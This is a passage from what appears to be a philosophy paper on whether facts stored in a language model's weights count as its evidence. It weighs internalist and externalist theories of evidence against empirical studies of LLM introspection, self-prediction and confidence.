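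Norman's case does not transfer well either. *The Subject's Perspective Objection to Externalism and Why it Fails* points out that BonJour compares Norman's belief to an unfounded hunch, which suggests that it strikes Norman as one. The equivalent for a model is unclear. It might be a low output probability, though a high one would not be much of a ground for belief, since Gemma gave a high probability to its wrong answer about the Volvo B58. Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, argues that BonJour's cases assume too easy a separation between a person's subjective perspective and the psychological processes behind it. That separation is harder still for a language model, because we would have to decide whether its perspective includes its activations, the text of its thinking, or only its answers.

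Both stories also concern beliefs that have already come to mind. They correspond to the model's answer about where Oasis played, which it retrieves but cannot cite a basis for. When the user asks which band played at the Boardwalk, the model retrieves nothing, so it is more like the man who could not recall what he had heard about the newscaster Mick Stuppagin.

### Smithies's argument from irrational conjunctions

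Smithies has an argument for access that does not rely on unusual faculties. It starts from how absurd it would be to believe "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, but I don't have justification to believe that they did". If J means "one has justification to believe that", his claim about access is:

Jp ↔ JJp

According to access internalism, one has justification to believe something if and only if one has justification to believe that one has that justification. Suppose an agent had justification to believe p but lacked justification to believe that it did. It would then have justification either to deny that it had justification for p or to suspend judgement about this. So it would have justification to believe "p, but I don't have justification to believe p", or "p, but it is an open question whether I have justification to believe p". Smithies thinks nobody can have justification to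 believe either of these. Conversely, suppose an agent had justification to believe that it had justification for p, but lacked justification for p. It could then justifiably believe "I have justification to believe p, but p is false", or "I have justification to believe p, but it is an open question whether p is true". These seem just as absurd.

A critic could accept that an agent sometimes has justification to believe "p, but I don't have justification to believe p". Smithies replies that nobody could know this conjunction, because knowing p would bring justification to believe it. Agents can work this out, and it is implausible that they could have justification to believe something they can know to be unknowable. A critic could also deny that justification for two claims always extends to their conjunction, since a careful author may have justification for each sentence in a book and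 still expect a mistake somewhere. Smithies answers that believing the two halves of the original conjunction separately is already irrational.

If the argument succeeds, it rules out a mixed case, in which the model has justification to answer "Oasis" but no justification to believe that it has this justification. The model could still have both or neither, so the argument does not show that the Oasis fact is outside the model's evidence. As Smithies acknowledges, the formula is compatible even with a theory on which everyone has justification to believe all and only truths. To get access internalism, he adds that the higher-order justification must come from reflection alone, meaning introspection and a priori reasoning. He argues that this best explains why the formula is true, since introspection reveals the mental states that provide justification and reasoning reveals what they support.

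Smithies's version also doesn't require the agent to be able to form the higher-order belief, which makes it less demanding. Agents can have justification for beliefs that they are too tired, distracted or dense to form properly, and Smithies uses this point to defend the claim that children and animals have justified beliefs. A model's inability to report what it stores therefore would not prove that it lacked access in his sense, which makes the view harder to test.

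On Smithies's view, a person who fails to retrieve a belief still has it. He considers Inga, a woman in a thought experiment by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street. Suppose that one day she fails to recall this. To find out whether she believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, she asks herself whether it is, a procedure Smithies takes from Gareth Evans. Nothing comes to mind, so she concludes that she has no such belief. Smithies regards her as irrational, because she still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street and also believes that she doesn't believe it. If the model believes that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, the same reasoning suggests that it keeps this belief when a question fails to retrieve it, and that it would be irrational for the model to deny having it.

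This depends on whether the stored fact is a belief. Smithies distinguishes beliefs from subdoxastic states. Cognitive scientists cite subdoxastic states to explain how a mind computes things, but these states are neither rational nor irrational and can't justify anything. Plausible examples are the states in human vision that help to work out an object's distance. If the Oasis fact is subdoxastic, failing to retrieve it is at most a malfunction, and the fact was never evidence.

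### Conscious access and functional access

Smithies has defended the view that a belief is a disposition to make conscious judgements. He rejects the stricter view that only current conscious experience can justify beliefs, because it leaves out background knowledge like Inga's. But on his account, background knowledge still justifies beliefs because of its connection with conscious states. In *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency*, Smithies gives a possible motive for restricting evidence in this way: perhaps conscious states are the only states whose presence or absence an agent is always in a position to know. Timothy Williamson denies that even conscious states meet that standard.

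If justification rests on consciousness and language models are not conscious, they have no evidence, whether a fact is in the weights, in the activations or in text the user has just pasted in. A model could recall every fact in Calderon and colleagues' benchmark and still have no justification for its answers. Its users could have excellent evidence about its reliability, but the model would not have that evidence itself. If models are conscious, a stored fact might count as evidence, provided that it disposes the model to make conscious judgements and not merely to produce the right output.

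An internalist could instead require only functional access. A system has functional access to information if it can retrieve the information and use it in reasoning and in answers, whether or not any of this is conscious. The stored fact then counts when thinking would retrieve it, as in the second row of the table, which researchers can test by asking questions. An internalist who takes this view gives up Smithies's reason for thinking that access has a special connection with justification. They also can no longer explain what is wrong with Norman's belief about the President, since he can reason from it perfectly well. To fault the belief, they would have to require functional access to its grounds too, and a model that recalled "the Boardwalk" without its source might then fail in the same way.

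The requirement of functional access may also be too easy to satisfy. A model connected to a search engine can bring millions of facts into its computation, but few internalists would say it possesses all of them before it searches. They need a way to distinguish information an agent has from information it can look up.

### Weights as memory or as a notebook

Clark and Chalmers devised Inga's case to challenge that distinction. They compare her with Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. Otto reads in the notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there, as Inga does after consulting her memory. They argue that if the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga, then he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook.

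Smithies thinks the roles of Otto's notebook and Inga's memory differ in what counts as a rational failure. If Otto misreads the page as "51st", he is mistaken, but it isn't irrational for him to trust what he seems to see. But when Inga's retrieval fails, she ends up with irrational beliefs about her own mind. Smithies concludes that Otto reaches his notebook through perception, and that its contents can't justify other beliefs the way Inga's memories can.

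By this standard, a pasted document or a search result resembles Otto's notebook because it reaches the model as input, which the model can misread. The weights instead determine how the model processes whatever text it receives, and the model does not consult a description of them before it answers. This makes them more like Inga's memory. Researchers can read some stored information with probes, but that does not make the weights like a notebook. Clark observes that if scientists could tap into someone's memories, the memories would still be hers, and Smithies agrees that the scientists would not be introspecting.

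Clark and Chalmers set four conditions for a notebook to hold beliefs, and the weights meet them unevenly:

- **Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook where it is relevant.** A model uses its weights for every answer.
- **The information is directly available without difficulty.** The fact about Oasis is easy to retrieve from the band's name but not from the club's.
- **Otto automatically endorses what he retrieves.** Tao and colleagues found models about to answer "unsure" when their next choice was correct, so endorsement is not automatic.
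- **Otto consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there because he did.** Training adjusts a model's weights to fit the text, whether or not the model ever endorsed what the text says.

Smithies regards the last condition as controversial, since people can believe things they never explicitly endorsed. He suggests requiring only that the notebook typically records whatever its owner endorses. A model with fixed weights fails this weaker condition too, because nothing it concludes in a conversation changes the weights.

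The weights contain no sentence about Oasis, but human memory may not contain such sentences either. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, reviews psychological research suggesting that people keep fragments and the gist of what they learn, and reconstruct the rest when something prompts them to remember. The prompt therefore partly determines the content, and what people store gives them only the potential to represent a fact. Frise concludes that if a belief requires a stored representation, people have no stored beliefs. If a belief is a set of dispositions, people can have stored beliefs, and the model's disposition to answer "the Boardwalk" is at least a candidate for one.

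So the weights are closer to memory than to a notebook, but for Smithies this isn't enough to make them evidence. He says that being inside the skull doesn't matter, and he allows for imaginary cases in which a person has only perceptual access to something in her own head. A model's weights could likewise be internal to it but inaccessible to introspection.

### Mentalism without access

Feldman and Conee drop the access requirement. Their view, mentalism, holds that only a mental difference can make a difference to justification. They argue for it with pairs of examples. In one, Bob and Ray are sitting in an air-conditioned hotel lobby, and both believe that it is very warm today because they read a forecast in yesterday's newspaper. Bob then goes outside and feels the heat, which gives him better justification than Ray. The weather was the same for both men, but Bob's mental state changed.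 Feldman and Conee find the same pattern in their other examples and generalise from it, though they admit that this is not a proof.

Mentalists can count stored information as evidence without counting everything an agent could easily find out. Alvin Goldman describes a train passenger who has woken from a nap but not yet opened his eyes. The passenger is disposed to experience the landscape as soon as he opens them, but he is surely not justified in beliefs about its details. Feldman and Conee answer that he has only the potential to acquire evidence, whereas someone who remembers the landscape already has it stored. A model that could search for Oasis's first gig is like the passenger, while a model with the fact in its weights is more like the person who remembers, if the weights realise mental states.

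If a model's stored states count as mental states, a stored fact can be evidence even when no amount of thinking would retrieve it. Feldman and Conee leave open which stored states count, but mentalism doesn't require that the agent be able to reach them. They also consider the view that justification for a claim automatically extends to its most elementary logical consequences. "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" and "the Boardwalk hosted Oasis's first gig" are about as closely related as two claims can be. On that view, the model has justification to name Oasis when a user asks about the club, and when it answers wrongly, it fails to use evidence it has.

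The stored fact may need justification of its own, however, and the model has probably kept no record of where the fact came from. Feldman and Conee discuss the similar case of Sally, who read last year that broccoli is healthy and has forgotten where. She may still be justified because she recalls the claim vividly and confidently, or because she has reason to trust her memory in general. They doubt that she is justified if she has neither supporting information nor reason to trust her memory. A model's reason to trust its memory might be stored information about how often models recall such facts correctly. If that information is mostly warnings, the Oasis fact could be a mental state and still justify very little.

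If neither the weights nor anything else in the model realises mental states, mentalism implies that the model has no evidence, as Smithies's view does for an unconscious system. If only the activations realise mental states, a stored fact cannot be evidence before the model retrieves it. Suppose two models have exactly the same activations when a user asks about the Boardwalk, but only one stores the fact about Oasis. They would be mentally alike at that moment and so would have the same evidence, although only one could name the club if the user asked about Oasis instead.

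## Can a language model reflect on what it has stored?

When a user asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a model might reply, "I know this one, but I can't bring it to mind." People say this when a name is on the tip of their tongue. The model's training text probably contains many such remarks, so the model could produce this one whether or not it stores the fact. Access internalists who require reflective access need to know whether anything in the model connects the remark with the stored fact.

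### What would count as reflective access

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a model to show introspective awareness. Three of these are that the model's description of its own state must be accurate, grounded and internal. A description is grounded if it causally depends on the state and would have been different if the state had been different. If a model calls itself a transformer only because its training taught it to say so, its description is accurate but not grounded. A description is internal if the causal route from the state to the description doesn't pass through the model's own output. A model that keeps writing about oceans could infer from its last few paragraphs that something was steering it towards oceans, but it would be using evidence available to any reader.

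Finally, the model must represent that it is in the state. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that make a model more likely to say "love", then ask it what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because of the stimulation. Its report would be accurate even though it had represented nothing about itself before producing the word. Similarly, a model can answer "Oasis" to the user's question without representing that it has the answer, which reflective access would require.

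A model might also infer that it probably stores this fact because large models usually store facts about famous bands. It could be right, but a model that lacked the fact would infer the same thing, so the report would not be grounded.

Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own states that outside observers lack. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, give the example that a person can tell she is hungry without watching her own behaviour, while other people have to go by her face or what she says. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, require such access for introspection. On their definition, a process counts only if it yields information about internal states more reliably than a third party could obtain it using the same amount of computation or less. This suggests a test in which researchers give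 another model the same text and see whether its guesses about the first model's states are as good as the first model's own reports.

### The lightweight account and its critics

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a less demanding standard for introspection. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism with the report. One of their examples concerns sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. They found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own temperature.

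Song and colleagues repeated this with different instructions. The model generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the setting was, and a low temperature when asked for a "factual" one. Another model that saw the same prompt and sentence could estimate the temperature just as well. A high temperature can make a sentence odd, and an odd sentence can lead the model to report a high temperature. The setting may therefore affect the report through a causal process, but one in which the model judges its sentence as any reader would.

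Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, argues that the lightweight account of introspection is too permissive. On her reading of the account, a system introspects when it represents its own mental states in a way that makes them accessible for guiding behaviour. One of her objections is that this fails to distinguish introspection from self-regulation. A phone that dims its screen when its battery is low represents its own state and acts on it, and if we ignore the word "mental", it is hard to see which of the account's conditions it fails to meet. Internalists should share this worry, since nobody thinks the phone has evidence about its battery.

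Zakharova also argues that language models lack the persistent subject that genuine introspection requires. If she is right, no experiment on self-reports could show that a model has reflective access. But her objection would also cause trouble for externalists, because E=K requires a knower. Internalists and externalists could both answer that a subject that lasts for only one conversation can still have evidence during it.

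### Models that predict themselves

Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access by fine-tuning one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical questions. They trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour, and the first model predicted its own responses better than the second did. According to *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, the idea behind the test is that a model introspects to the extent that it answers questions about itself accurately when nothing in its training directly indicates the answer.

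The first model may have had an advantage for other reasons. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that differences in two models' training data and biases could explain why one predicts itself better. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept the result as evidence of privileged access, but note that the model could succeed by simulating its own answer, without representing any of its own states.

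Simulation would be little help with the Boardwalk question. If the question fails to retrieve "Oasis", a simulation of answering it should fail too. The model would then correctly predict that it will get the answer wrong, but the simulation would not reveal what the model stores.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect* tested something closer to stored facts, a model's knowledge of grammar, which is in its weights. The researchers asked models questions about language, without any fine-tuning, and found that the models could not access this knowledge. This counts against reflective access to the weights, though the models were fairly small, and knowing a language may be unlike knowing a fact about a band, since people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules.

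### Concepts that researchers inject

Lindsey tested Anthropic's Claude models by changing their activations directly. To find a pattern for a word such as "bread", he prompted a model to talk about the word, recorded its activations and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts", asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activations while it responded. To succeed, the model had to report detecting a thought before mentioning the word, and identify the concept.

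Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the models in public use reported an injection in 100 trials. In one of the odder failures, the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean", then added that the ocean was calm. Lindsey also checked that the injections did not simply make the models say "yes" more often, by asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". He calls the ability highly unreliable and says he has only indirect evidence that the models represent their own states.

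Singh and colleagues suspected that the models were detecting only that something was unusual, not that someone had altered their activations. In Lindsey's trials the two always occurred together. To separate the two, the researchers added a condition in which they left the activations alone but used a prompt saying that the model was obsessed with some concept. They could not test Claude because outsiders cannot access its activations, but Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B showed the same pattern as Claude on the original task. Both models also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had changed. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

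A general sense that something is unusual would explain why a model says "yes", but not how it identifies "bread". The injected pattern might explain the identification by pushing the model towards the word, as in the example of "love". A model could therefore pass Lindsey's test by combining the two, without representing its own state. Singh and colleagues add that accuracy alone can't show whether a model is introspecting. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations were unusually large might be very accurate without counting as introspection.

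Another of Lindsey's experiments is harder to explain as the model detecting something unusual. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's response where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional, so the injection made it less likely to report that something was wrong. This suggests that the model used its earlier activations to judge the word, though a process that only checks whether a word fits what came before might produce the same result.

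A model may not be able to give such reports about everything in its activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) distinguishes the representations that a model can put into words from those it cannot. In theories of consciousness, a global workspace is a store whose contents many mental processes can use at once. An internalist who requires only functional access could treat the contents of such a workspace as the model's evidence. But a model that puts a representation of Oasis into words has so far said something only about the band, not about itself. And if a question doesn't bring the stored fact into the activations, the fact belongs to neither group of representations.

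### Accurate reports with the wrong cause

A model might correctly report that it stores a fact by inferring this from the fact's fame. Singh and colleagues found this kind of problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who gave models claims that conflicted with stored facts, such as that Rome is the capital of France. Steinmetz Yalon's team measured from the activations how strongly the stored answer and the false one each dominated, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the models to predict the group from examples. For the stored answer, Gemma-3-27B predicted the correct group 48% of the time. A probe given only the names "France" and "Rome", before the network had processed them in context, was right 57% of the time. Singh and colleagues suggest that the probe may have relied on simple properties of the names, such as how common they are. An outsider could also use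 these properties to predict the group.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, show how training can produce such reports. They fine-tuned a small Llama model to report how active one of its own neurons was, and on new text the reports correlated well with the true values. But when they replaced the neuron's value while the model was running, reports on neurons in late layers tracked the new value no better than chance, unless it was at the end of the text. The model had learned to estimate the value from other signals, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. Including replaced values in the training fixed most of the problem, but a model trained to report some neurons did not learn to report others.

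Researchers could make the same mistake with stored facts. If they trained a model to report whether it stores a fact, it might learn to answer "yes" for famous people and places. To test this, they could edit the fact about Oasis out of the weights and ask again. A grounded report would change, so if the answer were still "yes", it might be based on the band's fame.

Aoki and colleagues studied whether models can control their activations, not whether they can report them. They told a model to repeat one sentence and, after each turn, gave it a score from 0 to 100 based on a probe of its activations. Since the text never changed, the model could raise its score only by changing its internal state. Across four models and three sets of sentences, with 50 turns per session, the effects were small and inconsistent. This is weak evidence against reflective access, since people can know they are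 hungry without being able to make the hunger go away by trying.

### Preferences stored in the weights

Most of these experiments concern activations. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied reports about something training had stored in the weights. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. Gregor Samsa's choice of washing machine, for example, depended on five attributes, including noise and price. The researchers chose at random how much each attribute mattered, and the model had to learn this from examples of choices, without being told. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to rate each attribute's importance as a number.

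Partway through training, the model's choices correlated strongly with the intended preferences (0.82), but its reports correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything. So for a time, the model's weights held information that guided its choices but that it could hardly report.

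Where the information was stored seems to have mattered. The later model stored it in earlier layers, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this let existing mechanisms for putting things into words reach it. They tested this on Qwen3-14B, which did not learn to report its preferences when they trained all 40 layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, its reports became markedly more accurate. They also measured how far models used the same components for choosing and for reporting. The similarity was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others, which is evidence that the accurate reports were grounded. If facts are like preferences in this respect, a model could have access to only some of the facts it stores, depending on where training put them.

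But the model was answering a question about Gregor Samsa. It could have recalled what Samsa likes, as it would recall where Oasis first played, without representing anything about itself. Some philosophers think that people know their own beliefs in a similar way, as when Inga finds out where she believes the museum is by asking herself where it is. If that is enough for self-knowledge, the later model has some self-knowledge. However, a model that used this method would deny storing the fact about Oasis whenever a question failed to retrieve it.

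### Can a model tell before it answers?

Psychologists call a person's sense that she would recognise an answer she can't recall a feeling of knowing. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, looked for a functional equivalent by asking models "Can you answer this question correctly?" before they answered. They turned the response to a question q into a score:

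J(q) = P(yes | q) / (P(yes | q) + P(no | q))

They then compared the scores with whether the model's answers were correct. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a question the model gets right has a higher score than one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They measured AUROC before and after training the models on more facts, and again after also training the models to judge what they could answer.

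| Model | Correct answers before / after learning facts | AUROC before | AUROC after learning facts | AUROC after also training the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% / 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% / 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% / 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% / 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% / 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
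| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% / 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% / 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

All but the two smallest models could judge to some extent what they would get right. But when they learned new facts, six of the seven became worse at judging this. Qwen2.5-3B gained the most facts, and its judgement fell almost to chance. If the judgement came from inspecting what the model stores, we would expect it not to get worse as the store grew. The result fits better with a judgement based on cues, such as the familiarity of the topic, though the training could also have damaged a mechanism that did inspect the store. Fu and colleagues note that, on the psychologist Asher Koriat's account, people also infer their feeling of knowing from accessible cues rather than reading it directly from memory.

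Other studies ask for confidence in ways that make it hard to tell what the answer is based on. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tells models to consider the complexity of the reasoning, the number of steps and the possible failures before giving a percentage. The resulting number estimates the question's difficulty, which an outsider could also do. The confidence that models state after answering is often a poor guide to whether they are right. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that models from four families reported more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers, with scores of 0.28 to 0.36 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence can be near chance on questions where probes reach 0.6 to 0.8. The activations may therefore contain useful information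 that the stated confidence doesn't reflect.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tests models' behavior instead of their self-reports. In his Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or hands it to a teammate, and the two try to get as many right as possible. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should hand over the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman controlled for signs of difficulty that anyone could see, such as topic and question length, and for some models also for their estimates of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models still handed over questions they had got wrong in an earlier test more often than ones they had got right, but the effect was weak, with partial correlations of at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Newer models tended to do better. This is some evidence of privileged access,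 and it fits the small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found for probes on a model's own activations.

All of these tests measure whether a model can predict its own success. In the Boardwalk case, a model that says it can't answer is right, and the tests would score it as correct even though it stores the fact. A correct "yes" is also ambiguous, because the network may retrieve "Oasis" while processing the question and say "yes" for that reason, without having detected the fact before retrieving it.

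In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing for unretrieved facts by giving 16 open models the first token of the right answer and letting them continue. Where the answer had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. The cue gives away part of the answer, but the models also continued a correct beginning more confidently than an incorrect one of the same type and prior probability. So they seem to recognise the right beginning when someone supplies it. People in a tip-of-the-tongue state can often report a word's first letter unaided, but the models could rarely find the right beginning without help, because they ranked a wrong one higher. *Before the Word* (2026) warns that the comparison with people concerns a pattern of outcomes, not a shared mechanism.

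None of these studies tests whether a model can distinguish a fact that it stores but fails to retrieve from one that it doesn't store. Researchers could test this with the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues used. Gemma3-27B would be a good model to start with because many of the facts fall into each group. When asked about both groups, a model with reflective access would answer "I have this somewhere" more often for the facts it stores but fails to retrieve. Researchers would need to match the groups for fame, since models encode prominent facts more often, and check that another model could not predict a fact's group from the question alone. Gemini-3-Pro would be harder to test because it encodes nearly all of the facts.

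### Is thinking a form of reflection?

Human reflection often includes trying to remember. The man who had once heard about Mick Stuppagin might go through the newscasters he had been warned about until he remembered the warning, and most internalists would call that reflection. A model that lists bands and venues until it reaches Oasis seems to do much the same. Calderon and colleagues compare a model's thinking to the deliberate effort people make to resolve tip-of-the-tongue states, such as going over related ideas, though they don't claim that models work as human minds do.

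A model retrieves a fact from its weights when it writes, in its thinking text, that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk. A critic could compare the model reading this text to Otto reading his notebook. But Otto's notebook contains the museum's address before he opens it, whereas the thinking text is empty until the model writes it. Reading the line back only carries the result forward, as when someone talks to herself while trying to remember a name. Lindsey's ban on reports that pass through the model's output does not apply either, because it concerns reports about the model, and this fact is about Oasis.

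An internalist who requires only that the fact come to mind can treat thinking as both reflection and a second attempt at retrieval, since trying again to retrieve something is one way people reflect. But the internalist does need to check that the model retrieved the fact. The model might instead reason that the Boardwalk was in Manchester and that Oasis were the most famous Manchester band of their time. That is also reflection, but it gives the model different grounds for the same answer and doesn't show that the fact about the first gig was accessible.

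Thinking is less helpful if an internalist requires the model to be able to tell what it has stored. Once the model has written "Oasis", it can conclude that it had the fact stored, but so can anyone who reads the text. A model that invented a first gig for some other band could just as readily conclude that it had remembered one. Fu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B whether it could solve mathematics problems, and repeated the question as the model saw more of its own working. Its scores moved towards 0 or 1. They compared these scores with the model's final "yes" or "no", not with whether its solution was right, so the model became more certain but not necessarily more accurate.

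When a model's thinking fails to produce the name of the band, the only information it gains is that this attempt failed. A person who can't recall the name may still feel that she knows it, which gives her a reason to keep trying. A model would have a similar reason only if its computation differed between facts it stores and facts it lacks, and that difference could affect whether it continues thinking.

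## Why do externalists deny that evidence must be accessible?

If a model can't tell which facts it stores, an internalist who requires reflective access will deny that those facts are its evidence. Evidential externalists reply that no agent, including a human, could fully meet this requirement. Their arguments appeal to what evidence is used for and to the limits on what anyone can learn about their own mind by reflecting.

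### What evidence is for

E=K identifies an agent's total evidence with what the agent knows. In *E = K, but what about R?*, Williamson supports this view by considering how we use evidence. We rule out hypotheses that are inconsistent with it, look for the hypothesis that best explains it, and assess the probability of hypotheses conditional on it. A detective who knows that the suspect's fingerprints are on a window frame can rule out the hypothesis that he never touched it, explain the prints by supposing that he climbed in, and revise the probability that he is the burglar.

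The detective needs a proposition for all of this, something that can be true or false. The proposition that the suspect's prints are on the window frame is inconsistent with some hypotheses, but the frame itself is not inconsistent with any. Williamson argues that the proposition must also be true. Suppose the suspect never touched the frame and the prints are someone else's. If the detective's evidence still included the proposition that the prints were the suspect's, it would rule out the true hypothesis that he never touched the frame.

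The agent must also have some access to the proposition, since a laboratory report that the detective hasn't read isn't evidence for her. Williamson thinks the obvious form of access is knowledge. He adds in *Knowledge First* (2014) that we cannot use facts we don't know as evidence, and that when we gain new evidence by perception, we gain new knowledge. So defenders of E=K require a kind of access to the facts that make up an agent's evidence, but they deny that the agent must also be able to tell that those facts are part of it.

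E=K also allows most evidence to be public. Holocaust denial may fit a denier's own impressions and convictions very well, if he is consistent and narrow-minded enough. A theory that counts only those impressions and convictions as his evidence would have to treat his view as well supported. Williamson thinks this counts against such theories, because the evidence that matters consists mostly of publicly available historical facts.

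### Probability on what one knows

If E is the conjunction of everything an agent knows, the probability of a hypothesis h on the agent's evidence is

P(h | E) = P(h and E) / P(E)

This is the hypothesis's evidential probability. Known propositions are all true, so they never contradict each other, and each has an evidential probability of 1. A false hypothesis can still be very probable. If someone frames an innocent woman, true propositions about fingerprints and witnesses may make her guilt likely. Williamson places evidential probability between an agent's actual degree of confidence, which may be unreasonable, and objective chance, which doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

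Suppose a number from 1 to 100 is chosen at random, and a completely reliable device tells a player that the number is either 50 or an odd number below 50. That leaves 26 numbers, 25 of them odd, so the probability that the number is odd is 25/26, or about 0.96. A second message says that the number is either 50 or an odd number above 50. This message alone would also make the probability of an odd number 25/26. But the two messages together imply that the number is 50, so the probability that it is odd is 0.

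Williamson uses this example to show that we can't add up pieces of evidence like weights on a scale. It also shows how much a probability can depend on whether a fact that doesn't come to mind counts as evidence. Suppose the player heard the second message last week and still knows what it said, but doesn't think of it when she hears the first. The probability is 0 on E=K, but 0.96 if her evidence includes only what she is thinking about.

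### The case from inference

A critic could accept that evidence must be true but doubt that it must be known, since a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. Bird (2018), in *Evidence and Inference*, argues that evidence must be known because of what it allows people to infer. He proposes that a proposition is part of an agent's evidence if and only if the agent can gain knowledge through a faultless inference that needs the proposition as a premise.

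One half of this claim is that all evidence can support knowledge. Bird points out that we reject any hypothesis that is inconsistent with our evidence, but we don't reject every hypothesis that conflicts with our beliefs, because we may need to give up the belief instead. The best explanation of this difference is that evidence is always true. A faultless inference from evidence then leads to a conclusion that is both true and justified. Justified true beliefs that fall short of knowledge usually rest on a false step, and this inference contains none.

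The other half is that whatever can support knowledge in this way is evidence. If this were false, someone accused of having no evidence for her conclusion could reply that she had inferred it from something that wasn't evidence but was just as good. We would then have little reason to care what our evidence was.

Bird concludes that evidence and knowledge coincide. The argument assumes that people can't gain knowledge by inference from something they don't know, and that assumption is open to question. Suppose a teacher counts 41 pupils waiting for a coach with 60 seats and concludes that there are enough seats. In fact there are 42. She seems to know that there are enough seats, though she inferred it from a falsehood. Williamson warns against alleged counterexamples that confuse a proposition with the claim that it is approximately true. The teacher does know that there are about 41 pupils,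 and this supports her conclusion, but it is less clear that she reasoned from it.

Bird also rejects the idea that only what we learn directly, for example by perception, can be evidence. Suppose someone infers q from p, forgets p, and later infers r from q. If only p could be evidence, she would now have no evidence for r, even though she knows q. Human memory tends to keep conclusions and lose the observations behind them. Likewise, if a language model knows a fact, then on E=K that fact is part of its evidence, even if the model kept no record of the source.

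### Not being able to tell what is missing

E=K implies that agents can be wrong about what their evidence is. In Williamson's example, a visitor to a zoo sees a mule cleverly painted to look like a zebra. He thinks he has seen a zebra and that this is part of his evidence. It can't be part of his evidence, because he hasn't seen a zebra, but he is in no position to know that.

If the visitor's evidence is only that the animal looks like a zebra, as an internalist could say, then a visitor who sees a real zebra has no better evidence. Salow argues in *Elusive Externalism* that this approach would leave us with very little evidence. Nearly all our ways of gathering information sometimes go wrong without warning, and their results would count as evidence only when we could already rule out a malfunction. Salow therefore thinks that every externalist should reject "negative access", the principle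 that when something is not part of an agent's evidence, the agent has conclusive evidence that it is not.

Negative access can fail even when nobody makes a mistake. Williamson imagines an animal that takes in information through several senses. To find out that its evidence doesn't include a certain fact, it would have to search everything it knows, which would take time. It might wait five minutes for a signal that it had found the fact before giving up, and until then, for all it knows, the signal could still come. A model that lists bands in its thinking while searching for one that started at the Boardwalk is in a similar position, since the names so far don't show whether the next one will be the answer.

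### A feeling that fades

A condition is luminous if anyone in it is always in a position to know that they are in it. Being in pain and feeling cold seem to be good candidates. In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson argues that even these are not luminous. Berker goes through his argument premise by premise in *Luminosity Regained*.

A woman feels freezing cold at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold. Divide the morning into 99 moments, and suppose that her confidence that she feels cold falls from 0.99 at the first moment to 0.01 at the last, in steps of 0.01. The argument then has four premises:

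1. If she feels cold at a moment, she knows at that moment that she does.
2. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she feels cold at the next.
3. She feels cold at moment 1.
4. She does not feel cold at moment 99.

If feeling cold is luminous, the first premise is true, because she is doing everything she can to find out whether she feels cold. The first two premises together imply that if she feels cold at any moment, she also feels cold at the next. Applying this 98 times from moment 1 implies that she feels cold at moment 99, which contradicts the fourth premise. Williamson rejects the first premise and keeps the other three.

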